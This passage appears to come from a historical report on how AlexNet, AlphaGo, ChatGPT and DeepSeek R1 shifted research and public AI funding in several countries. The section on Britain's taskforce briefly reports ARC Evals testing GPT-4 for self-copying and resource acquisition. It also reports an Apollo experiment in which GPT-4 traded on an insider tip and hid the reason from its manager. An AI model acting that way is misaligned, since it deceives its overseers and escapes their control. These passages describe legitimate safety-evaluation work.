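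Their best entry, which was trained on extra ImageNet pictures, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. With only the contest's own training set, AlexNet's error was 16.4%, still 9.8 percentage points ahead. The table gives the winning errors without extra data, most of them from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Winning method |
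| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed image features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | AlexNet |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Deep neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Deep neural network |
| 2015 | 3.57% | Deep neural network |
| 2017 | 2.25% | Deep neural network |

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) notes that the organisers changed some categories between 2010 and 2012, so the first rows aren't perfectly comparable. The change was much too small to explain the drop in error in 2012. A trained person had an error rate of about 5%, which the winning program beat in 2015.

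### Why this result persuaded people

Deep neural networks had produced impressive results before AlexNet. Neural networks had made large gains in speech recognition. In 2011 a group in Lugano, Switzerland, won a contest to recognise German traffic signs with a score of 99.46%, as Markoff (2012) reported in the New York Times. The best of 32 people scored 99.22%. But there are only a few dozen kinds of traffic sign, all designed to be easy to tell apart, so a researcher who worked on photographs of ordinary objects could reasonably doubt that the method would work on them.

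The ImageNet result was much harder to dismiss. Computer vision researchers had built the test themselves and competed on it for two years with their best methods. The organisers kept the test labels and did the scoring, so the Toronto team couldn't have tuned its program to the answers, even by accident. In the earlier example of a funder deciding whether to switch approaches, a 7% chance that the report was mistaken was enough to prevent the switch. A contest like this makes that chance much smaller before anyone tries to replicate the result.

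The size of the lead also mattered. The winning error had fallen by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, so 9.8 points represented about four years' progress at that rate. On a test of 100,000 pictures, it meant about 9,800 more correct answers, far more than luck could explain. A lead this large made it hard to justify keeping the existing systems, whereas a lead of half a point might only have persuaded people to add a neural network to them.

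Other laboratories could also repeat the work, because researchers could download the pictures, Krizhevsky published his code, and the graphics cards cost about as much as a good laptop. In 2013 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released Caffe, free software that came with a trained network very similar to AlexNet. A student could start from a working system instead of learning skills that only a handful of laboratories had. Oncogene research had spread in the same way among the cancer researchers Fujimura studied, who needed manuals and mail-order enzymes to take it up.

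A researcher whom Cardon and colleagues quote at length recalls that when Krizhevsky presented the result at a conference, experts raised objections he could hardly answer. In the researcher's account, Li asked LeCun whether the network was fundamentally different from his models of the 1980s, and LeCun said it wasn't. If that exchange is accurate, a single success did more for the approach than two decades of argument. But the account may be embellished, since it describes Krizhevsky, then a graduate student in his twenties, as about 17 and gives error rates that don't match the official ones.

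### How quickly researchers switched

Entries to the ImageNet contest are the clearest measure of the change. In 2012 AlexNet was the only deep neural network among the leading entries. Most entries used one in 2013, and nearly all did in 2014. This was redirection as well as growth, because teams that had spent years designing image features by hand stopped entering programs that relied on them. The entries cover only people who chose to compete on ImageNet. Competing gave them a reason to copy the previous year's winner, and researchers with other aims had less reason to switch quickly.

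Counts of papers cover more of the field. In *Deep learning, deep change?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) identified deep learning papers in a large online collection of preprints, which are papers posted before formal publication. They found that the number of these papers grew rapidly and that deep learning spread into many other areas of computer science. Machine-learning researchers were also becoming more likely to post preprints in those years, so raw counts probably exaggerate the change somewhat.

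The same team's *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the variety of topics had stopped increasing in recent years, even though the number of papers continued to rise. Research involving companies was less varied than university research and had more influence on later work. Companies also concentrated more heavily on deep learning methods that needed a lot of data and computing power. Once an approach becomes dominant, the next small group with a different idea may face an even more uniform mainstream, now backed by large companies.

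### The auction of Hinton's company

Within weeks of the contest, companies were competing to hire Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. The three formed a company, DNNresearch, with no products and no other staff, and auctioned it by email in December 2012 during a machine-learning conference at Lake Tahoe. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind, then a small London start-up. The price might well have gone higher, but Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and sold to Google because he preferred to work there.

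That was nearly $15 million per person. Google could have copied nearly all of the technology from the published paper, so it was mostly paying for the people and their skill at getting such networks to work. Bengio stayed in Montreal, but Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to run a new AI laboratory, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng of Stanford, another deep learning researcher, in 2014.

AlexNet explains only part of the companies' interest in neural networks. In the summer of 2012, before the contest, Ng and Jeff Dean had trained a large neural network at Google on 16,000 processors. Google and Microsoft were also using neural networks for speech. These companies had enormous amounts of data, and their products could use better recognition immediately, so they could justify risking a lot of money on the method without waiting for scientists to agree. AlexNet seems to have turned that interest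 into competition.

### When governments changed their programmes

DARPA was funding deep learning before AlexNet. Its Deep Learning programme began in 2009 according to Alspector and Dietterich, or in 2010 according to DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020). It funded researchers at New York University, Montreal, Stanford, Berkeley and Pennsylvania State University. An earlier DARPA programme, on robots that learned to drive across rough ground, had supported LeCun's work on convolutional networks. Its manager, Larry Jackel, knew the work from his time as LeCun's boss at Bell Laboratories, and had some power to keep it going while it was out of fashion.

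DARPA now presents its Deep Learning programme as a foundation of the AI boom. The programme did support several researchers who were important to the boom, but its stated goal was to reduce the need for human labelling by learning from unlabelled data. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition using 1.2 million labelled pictures and backpropagation, a training method popularised in 1986. The programme deserves more credit for keeping researchers in the field than for choosing the technique that succeeded.

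DARPA made its largest commitment in September 2018, when it announced AI Next, a campaign with $2 billion over five years for new and existing programmes. This was six years after AlexNet, and other events had drawn attention to AI by then, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole sum to AlexNet. The campaign's aims also went beyond doing more deep learning. I-Connect007's *DARPA's $2 Billion Campaign to Develop Next Wave of AI Technologies* lists goals that mostly addressed deep learning's weaknesses: systems that could explain their decisions, use common sense, and manage with less data and power.

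Europe's best-known funding decision of the period was to support brain simulation. In January 2013, about three months after AlexNet's victory, the European Commission chose two flagship projects, one on graphene and the other the Human Brain Project, whose leaders wanted to simulate the brain in detail on supercomputers. The selection was well under way when AlexNet won, and the Commission could hardly have restarted it because of an image-recognition contest. Still, the case shows how little a breakthrough can change a funding decision that is nearly finished. Europe's large AI programmes came later in the decade.

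Canada is the strongest example of government funding following researchers. In its March 2017 budget, the government provided C$125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which it asked CIFAR to run. The money supported institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. Bengio led the Montreal institute, and Hinton became chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute in Toronto, which Ontario and companies also funded.

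The strategy does well on the three tests. There is no sign that Canada had planned a programme like this before 2012. Much of the money went to deep learning, although Edmonton was better known for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. The people behind the breakthrough also benefited, so this wasn't displacement. But the strategy came four and a half years after the breakthrough, and DeepMind's AlphaGo had made headlines in the meantime. The government's stated aim was to attract and keep AI researchers, which had become urgent mainly because American companies were hiring them.

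The sums support the view that companies led the shift. Canada's national strategy cost an average of C$25 million a year over five years, considerably less than Google had paid for three people in 2012. Public money mattered most before the breakthrough, when it was scarce and few companies were interested, and again afterwards, when governments were trying to keep researchers who had become more expensive to hire.

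### Were they neglected outsiders?

The AlexNet team fits the label of a small independent group quite well. Three people did the work at a university, using about $1,000 worth of graphics cards, and no company or large state programme directed them. None of them had made a reputation in computer vision, but the group had standing in science through Hinton, who had been a professor for decades, was a Fellow of the Royal Society, and had helped write one of the most famous papers in his field.

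Public funders had also supported the group. Cardon and colleagues call CIFAR its "exclusive support" during the lean years, but LeCun and Bengio also had money from DARPA, and all three had university posts. Public money helped pay for ImageNet too. The 2009 paper that introduced it acknowledges a US National Science Foundation grant to one of its authors, along with money from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo. However, Li has said that reviewers rejected her applications for federal grants to build it.

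The three researchers in Toronto also depended on work they could never have paid for themselves. Thousands of online workers had labelled the pictures, and Nvidia had spent years developing cards and software for a much larger market. A small group could make the decisive demonstration in 2012 with two graphics cards because other people had already covered most of the costs.

Cardon and colleagues examine how supporters of neural networks persuaded other researchers, in addition to winning the contest. Hinton's term "deep learning" made rival methods sound shallow. The group also changed the standard for success from mathematical guarantees and models that people could understand to accurate predictions on large amounts of real data. Neural networks were better by that standard, so their success wasn't just a result of publicity. But this didn't answer the objection of researchers who cared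 about explaining a system's decisions, and a few years later DARPA was funding work on that problem.

Later accounts simplify the story into one of a few believers who endured a long AI winter and then suddenly triumphed. Cardon and colleagues are sceptical of simple histories, yet they open with a version of this one, and the three researchers they interviewed had all taken part in the revival. Even researchers whose work succeeded dispute who deserves credit. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Lugano won the traffic-sign contest, has argued for years that the usual histories leave out earlier work, including his own.

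No comparable interviews exist with people who spent the same years on approaches that never worked. Many of them may have been just as persistent and as sure that they only needed more data or faster computers. Denicoff, the official who had watched Rosenblatt fail to find larger grants, said he had often heard researchers insist that one more year, or one more million dollars, would have been enough.

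## Why did governments act after AlphaGo and ChatGPT?

AlexNet changed what researchers did within a year or two, while most governments took much longer to react. Governments responded faster to AlphaGo and ChatGPT. Ministers in Seoul and London acted within days or months, although many AI researchers already knew the methods behind both systems. The organisations that built them had started small, but large companies had bought one and were financing the other well before these results.

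### How small were DeepMind and OpenAI?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, so the company came partly out of the same circle as OpenCog. Its early backers included Peter Thiel's investment firm, Elon Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It raised roughly $50 million, about twice what Goertzel had wanted for the toddler-level AI he planned. In December 2013, DeepMind showed that one neural network design could learn seven Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. Google bought the company the following month for a reported £400 million.

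DeepMind in 2013 was a fairly good example of a small independent group, and its demonstrations attracted a buyer. By March 2016 it had a few hundred staff and could use Google's computers. The paper describing AlphaGo had only 20 authors, but the main version that ran on many machines used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics cards, compared with AlexNet's two graphics cards.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders included Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators. They announced $1 billion in pledges, of which only about $130 million arrived as donations. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which also built it a supercomputer. Microsoft had invested about $3 billion by the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI was then small compared with Google, with fewer than 400 employees,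 but hardly any university department could have afforded to build its models.

### South Korea's response to AlphaGo

AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it searched ahead through the moves they rated highly. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind published the result and method in January 2016, and no government announced a programme because of it. Between 9 and 15 March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in Seoul. DeepMind estimated that more than 200 million people watched.

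Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced that South Korea would spend a trillion won on AI over about five years. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* converts this to roughly $860 million and quotes Park as saying that Korea was "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

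Officials can't design a five-year programme in two days, so at least part of South Korea's plan was probably in preparation before the AlphaGo match. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* describes a research institute that several private companies were already setting up near Seoul, and reports that the science ministry promised to support its main projects once it opened. But the match probably also raised the government's interest in AI. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the NZ Herald that the government had paid AI little attention before the match, and that investing in it afterwards became a "popular government catchphrase". That popularity also gave ministries a strong incentive to count existing work towards the trillion won, so the figure may overstate new spending.

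The institute belonged to Korean companies, and the money was for Korean research. DeepMind got none of it and didn't need any.

### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment?

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "New Generation" AI development plan in July 2017. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's win a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider AI strategy at once. Axios (2017) repeated the phrase from the New York Times. The investor Kai-Fu Lee applies it to a different match, in which AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie of China, in May 2017.

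The State Council published its plan only about two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, which leaves little time for that match to have prompted it. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 16 months before the plan. Most of the dates below come from Ding.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 2006 | A 15-year science plan launches 16 "megaprojects" and stresses home-grown innovation |
| 2015 | "Made in China 2025" and "Internet Plus", two industrial programmes, begin |
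| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Ministries publish a robotics plan; military thinkers hold a workshop on the match |
| May 2016 | Four agencies publish a three-year plan for "Internet Plus" and AI |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 new megaprojects, none of them for AI |
| February 2017 | The government adds AI as the sixteenth |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
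| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its national plan |

Ding calls it a myth that China's AI planning started with the 2017 plan. Companies and local governments were already at work, and crucial elements of the plan came from earlier science programmes. Two other early commentators agree. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, Rogier Creemers calls the plan a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, describes it as old-school central planning and says it was much anticipated.

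This doesn't rule out AlphaGo's influence, because the older programmes were about science and manufacturing in general. Nearly all the AI-specific plans that Ding lists date from 2016 or later. The robotics plan and the "Internet Plus" plan followed the Seoul match so closely that officials must have drafted much of them beforehand, but the decisions made in 2017 did not follow it so closely.

The megaproject list doesn't fit either side's account well. Four months after the match, Chinese officials announced 15 national priorities that did not include AI, which is odd if the government saw the match as a Sputnik moment. Seven months later they reopened the list to add AI. Perhaps the first list was nearly final in March 2016, and it took the rest of the year to win the argument for AI. In that case, AlphaGo would have raised the priority of something China was already doing, and perhaps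 brought the national plan forward.

Competition with the United States was also a cause of the State Council's plan. The Chinese military had revised its modernisation plans to invest more in AI two years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, after the US Defense Department announced a new technology strategy in 2014. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and some analysts see similarities between those reports and the State Council's plan. Ding thinks American policy may have served partly as a template, though he warns that foreign observers tend to assume others react as they would. AlphaGo's effect on the Chinese public is easier to see. Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" peaked for 2016 right after the match with Lee Sedol. By May 2017 the authorities were worried enough about national pride to ban media coverage of the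 match with Ke Jie.

The plan's figures are targets for industrial output, though people often quote them as if they were a research budget. The core AI industry was to produce 150 billion yuan a year by 2020 and a trillion by 2030. One market-research firm put the industry at about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target required tenfold growth in three years. Megaproject status does bring grants, but Ding notes a cynical view that megaprojects mostly repackage existing programmes, so it is unclear how much money China moved to AI from other research. Neural networks did benefit. In October 2017 the science ministry announced a project to develop chips for them, with the aim of beating an Nvidia chip twentyfold on performance and energy efficiency.

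### ChatGPT, Google and the US research computer

OpenAI made ChatGPT by adding a chat window to a language model much like those it had been selling to programmers for months, and training the model further using people's ratings of its answers. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

Google had less to learn from ChatGPT than almost any other company, because its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design ChatGPT uses, in 2017. It had also demonstrated its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 without releasing it widely. Google had reason to be cautious, since a chatbot that invents facts could damage a search engine's reputation and might earn less from advertising. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had reassigned teams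 to work on AI products. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, and in April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

Google redirected its work on a large scale within weeks because it no longer thought it could safely wait. ChatGPT's popularity was better evidence of that risk than any scientific paper, though it didn't change Google's view of how to build AI.

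ChatGPT had much less influence on the US government's best-known programme of the period, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which aims to give university researchers computing power and data that otherwise only companies can afford. Stanford researchers, including Fei-Fei Li, the creator of ImageNet, were campaigning for something like it in 2020. A law passed at the start of 2021 required a task force to design it, and the task force published an interim report in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release.

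The task force's final report was not a response to ChatGPT, although it came out soon after ChatGPT's release, in January 2023. In it, the task force requested $2.6 billion over six years. President Biden ordered a pilot that October, and it opened in January 2024 using resources that agencies already had and contributions from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. ChatGPT may have helped to get the pilot started, but the task force did not get the $2.6 billion.

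### Britain's taskforce changes its purpose

Britain moved faster, announcing a taskforce in March 2023 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. On 24 April the government gave it £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* mentions ChatGPT in its opening summary, and this time no earlier plan seems to account for the money. The announcement focused mostly on economic growth, better public services and "sovereign" national capabilities, with safety as a condition for public trust. The taskforce was to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. A separate £900 million for computing originated earlier, in an official review that began in 2022.

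By September the same body's mission had changed. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on the day it took that name, describes the mission as building a research team inside government to evaluate risk from the most capable models. The report argues that independent testing was necessary because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

This followed a change in the argument about AI rather than a new model, since no startling one came out between April and September. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, wrote an essay in the Financial Times arguing for a slowdown in what he called a race to "God-like AI". Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic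 in May. A few days later the Center for AI Safety, a small non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The three executives signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. In June Sunak made Hogarth chair of the taskforce, and the UK government quoted him saying that "we owe it to our children" to make sure AI develops safely.

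Small safety groups then supplied much of the expertise. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had about 1,500 civil servants but employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. The taskforce hired people who had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, as well as at DeepMind and Microsoft. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), joined its advisory board. Its first partners included ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, now a separate organisation called METR. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals had tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help. Few other people had tried to measure this, so a government that wanted such tests quickly had few groups to ask.

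Apollo Research launched in London in May 2023 to study whether AI models might deceive the people using them. By 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had made it one of 11 partner organisations, and that week Apollo presented an experiment at the government's AI Safety Summit. It had set up GPT-4 as a trader at an imaginary firm and sent it an insider tip. The model often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. This was a real demonstration, but by then the taskforce already had its money, its new purpose and its partnership with Apollo.

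The safety groups deserve only part of the credit. The company heads and Turing Award winners who repeated their warnings had far more prestige, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead on something. The £100 million would have covered little of the cost of a national rival to ChatGPT, since Microsoft had just promised OpenAI a reported $10 billion, but it could pay for a very good testing team. Still, the change of purpose is one of the clearer examples of redirection in AI. The government kept the total at £100 million but moved it from buying and building models towards testing them, as the safety groups had been recommending.

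### What the taskforce became

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its *Fourth progress report* counted more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Two years later its total staff was about 100, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which ranks the institute among the largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind.

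The institute has survived two changes of prime minister. That wasn't inevitable, since the Labour government that took office in July 2024 shelved the previous government's largest computing project within weeks and didn't revive a version of it until the next year. The science ministry's research budget (DSIT, 2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years, enough to maintain its existing operations. The four-year total of £240 million is 0.4% of the ministry's £58.5 billion research spending for that period.

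In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over the same four years, this would raise its budget to about £90 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the increase with recent security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. If that is right, events again prompted the government to act, but this time it already had an institution to fund.

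The institute now also has the attention of the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to him that AI capabilities could, on the current course, exceed people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

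Most of the money has stayed inside government. The AI Security Institute puts its research grants to outsiders at more than £15 million. The safety groups' approach won public funding, but the groups got only a modest share of it. They also gained influence and faced some competition for staff. This mildly displaced the groups, though many of them would have chosen that outcome.

### EleutherAI and BigScience

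EleutherAI was a better match for the lone outsiders of Goertzel's thesis than either DeepMind or OpenAI. It began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, a chat service, who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. They assembled a large public collection of training text, the Pile, and released a series of models. The largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters and had processed about 472 billion pieces of text. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that is

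6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (472 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²² operations,

or a little under a fifth of what GPT-3 took. Google and CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, donated the computing for EleutherAI's models.

Researchers widely used EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile, and its models, but governments hardly reacted. The closest EleutherAI came to public funding was in autumn 2022, when it and partners, including a laboratory at the University of Montreal, won time on Summit, a US government supercomputer. They won it through an annual competition open to all sciences, not a programme created in response to EleutherAI's work.

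BigScience had public support before it had a model. It grew out of talks in early 2021 between Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and the operators of France's national computing facilities. France had bought the Jean Zay supercomputer partly for AI research under its 2018 national strategy, and BigScience received time on it worth an estimated €3 million. More than 1,000 researchers took part, most of them as volunteers, so the project was neither small nor wholly independent of the state. In July 2022 it released BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters that handled 46 human languages. Training BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than training GPT-3 did.

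France redirected computing hours on the Jean Zay supercomputer that other scientists would otherwise have used. It did so because a few officials agreed to a specific request that suited a machine they already had, and no minister had to be impressed first.

### Visibility, rivalry and a ready proposal

BLOOM and ChatGPT came out less than five months apart. BLOOM was an open model about the size of GPT-3, but running it took a rack of expensive graphics cards, whereas anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also much better at following instructions, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of publicity. AlphaGo's two matches come closer to doing so. Its method and its win over Fan Hui were public in January 2016, but the Korean government acted in March, after Koreans had watched their champion, Lee Sedol, lose on television. Lee was a far stronger player than Fan,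 which made the second win more impressive, but a ministry deciding whether to fund neural networks would have learned most of what it needed from the first.

AlphaGo also made headlines in the United States, but the US government launched nothing like the Korean programme that spring, so visibility doesn't explain the difference. An American company owned AlphaGo, which gave the US government little reason to feel behind. South Korea and China did feel behind, and they spent their money at home, much as the United States had after Sputnik. National ambition contributed differently to Britain's response in 2023, when ministers wanted a part of AI in which the country could plausibly come first.

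Governments mostly spent the money on plans that already existed. Korea had a company institute in preparation, and China had its megaprojects. Britain was the exception, and its case is the most useful to a small group. Its taskforce had £100 million and a vague purpose, and a few non-profits with a handful of staff each could specify what to test and lend the people to do it. OpenAI had opened the policy window, but these non-profits were prepared to use it. EleutherAI had produced far more impressive software, but it was not asking any government for a programme.

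## What did DeepSeek change in research and public spending?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that solved hard problems about as well as the best model OpenAI then sold. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors began to doubt that AI would need so many chips. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". He used the phrase more loosely than Goertzel had, but R1's release had several features Goertzel wanted, including a little-known team and a result that anybody could download.

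### How small was DeepSeek?

High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade shares, created DeepSeek in 2023 as an independent research group under the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Fortune (2025) reported that the fund still managed about $8 billion. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put DeepSeek's staff at about 150. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang described the team as mostly new graduates and doctoral students from top Chinese universities.

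DeepSeek had no outside investors. According to Patel and colleagues, few were interested in 2023 because it had no business model. GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now* reported that by March 2025, after R1's release, Tencent and Alibaba had tried to invest, but Liang had not accepted. Liang had said in the 2024 interview that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the US ban on selling advanced chips to China.

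DeepSeek nevertheless had a lot of chips. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s in 2021, before the ban. Patel and colleagues believed that by January 2025 the two companies shared about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's next generation, Hopper. Around 10,000 of those were H800s, which Nvidia had made with slower connections between chips to comply with the first export rules.

So DeepSeek was only partly a small independent group. It had few people, and there is no sign that a leading company or the Chinese state directed it, but it had far more money than a university department. Patel and colleagues were confident that its chips had cost more than $500 million, 20 times what Goertzel had asked for in 2010.

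### What R1 cost

Much of the excitement came from a report that DeepSeek had built its model for $6 million. That figure is real, but it covers only part of DeepSeek's spending, and people often compared it with other companies' total budgets.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training of V3, the model underneath R1 | $5.576 million | DeepSeek |
| Turning V3 into R1 | $294,000 | DeepSeek |
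| Chips bought over the company's history | More than $500 million | Outside estimate |
| All servers | $1.3–1.6 billion | Outside estimate |

The first figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Its researchers said the figure excluded all earlier research and experiments. The second figure became public in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 512 chips ran for about 198 hours to train a first version and about 80 hours to train the final one, and preparing the training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The second figure does not include the cost of V3, so the final training of both models cost about $5.9 million in total.

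Estimates of hardware spending are much less certain. Patel and colleagues put the servers at about $1.6 billion, but OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the same analysis, gives $1.3 billion. High-Flyer also used some of these machines for trading, so DeepSeek's share would be lower.

The cost of the final run is believable, because outsiders can roughly work it out. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, and only those count in the rule of thumb for training compute. It processed 14.8 trillion pieces of text, so

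6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A more detailed calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The paper concludes that V3 followed the known relationship between size, data and computation.

V3 was still much cheaper to train than Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, while V3 used only 37 billion. That is also about an 11-fold difference, so V3's design alone could account for a gap of this size.

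Patel and colleagues argue that the saving was less unusual than it seemed. They cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. People often compared V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older. At the estimated rate, the computation needed would have more than halved in those seven months. This explains some of the difference, but far from all of the gap with Llama.

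### What was new

V3 uses so few of its parameters at a time because it is a "mixture of experts". Parts of the network consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a simple scoring step picks a few of them for each piece of text. Google researchers had used this design years before. DeepSeek used more and smaller experts and found a better way to spread the work among them. The training program slightly lowers an expert's chance of selection when it is overloaded and raises it again when it is idle.

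DeepSeek also reduced the memory that a model needs while it generates text. A language model normally stores intermediate results for all the text so far, which soon fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed version. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93%. DeepSeek had introduced this method in May 2024 with its previous model, V2. Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed, even though DeepSeek set prices so low that ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese companies cut theirs.

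R1 added reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Developers had previously taught models to reason mainly by showing them worked solutions that people had written. DeepSeek's researchers took the basic V3 model and used problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics with a single numerical answer, or programming tasks with tests. Training repeated four steps:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same problem.
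2. A program gave each answer a score, mainly for being right, and also for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The program compared each score with the average of the 16.
4. It adjusted the weights so that the model became more likely to write the better-than-average answers and less likely to write the others. A limit on the size of each adjustment kept training stable.

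This procedure is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had published in early 2024. The comparison in the third step is

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the model gets all 16 right or all 16 wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard. The usual method before GRPO trained a second network to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a good deal of computation.

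DeepSeek called the first result R1-Zero. During training, its accuracy on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to go back over its steps without having been given examples of this. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English partway through. The researchers therefore trained R1 in several stages, beginning with a few thousand readable examples and alternating reinforcement learning with ordinary training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they used neural networks to score qualities like helpfulness only at the end. A model can learn to exploit mistakes in such a scorer, which is much harder when a program checks the answer.

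OpenAI had shown with its o1 model in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce this kind of reasoning, but it had not explained how. R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.7% for o1. Because o1 had already reached similar scores, R1 was useful to researchers mainly for its method and weights, rather than as evidence of what was possible.

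### What other researchers did

R1's training method was cheap to reproduce on a small scale. Within a week, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had used similar training to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to solve a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing. Hugging Face started a public project to reconstruct the parts of the method that DeepSeek had not released, including its training data. By March, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University had published an improved version of GRPO with its code.

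By September R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun of Ohio State University said that R1 might have inspired almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models "one way or another". Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the *Nature* paper and whose employer, Hugging Face, benefits when open models are popular, said R1 had started a revolution. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review, so others could check and improve its algorithms.

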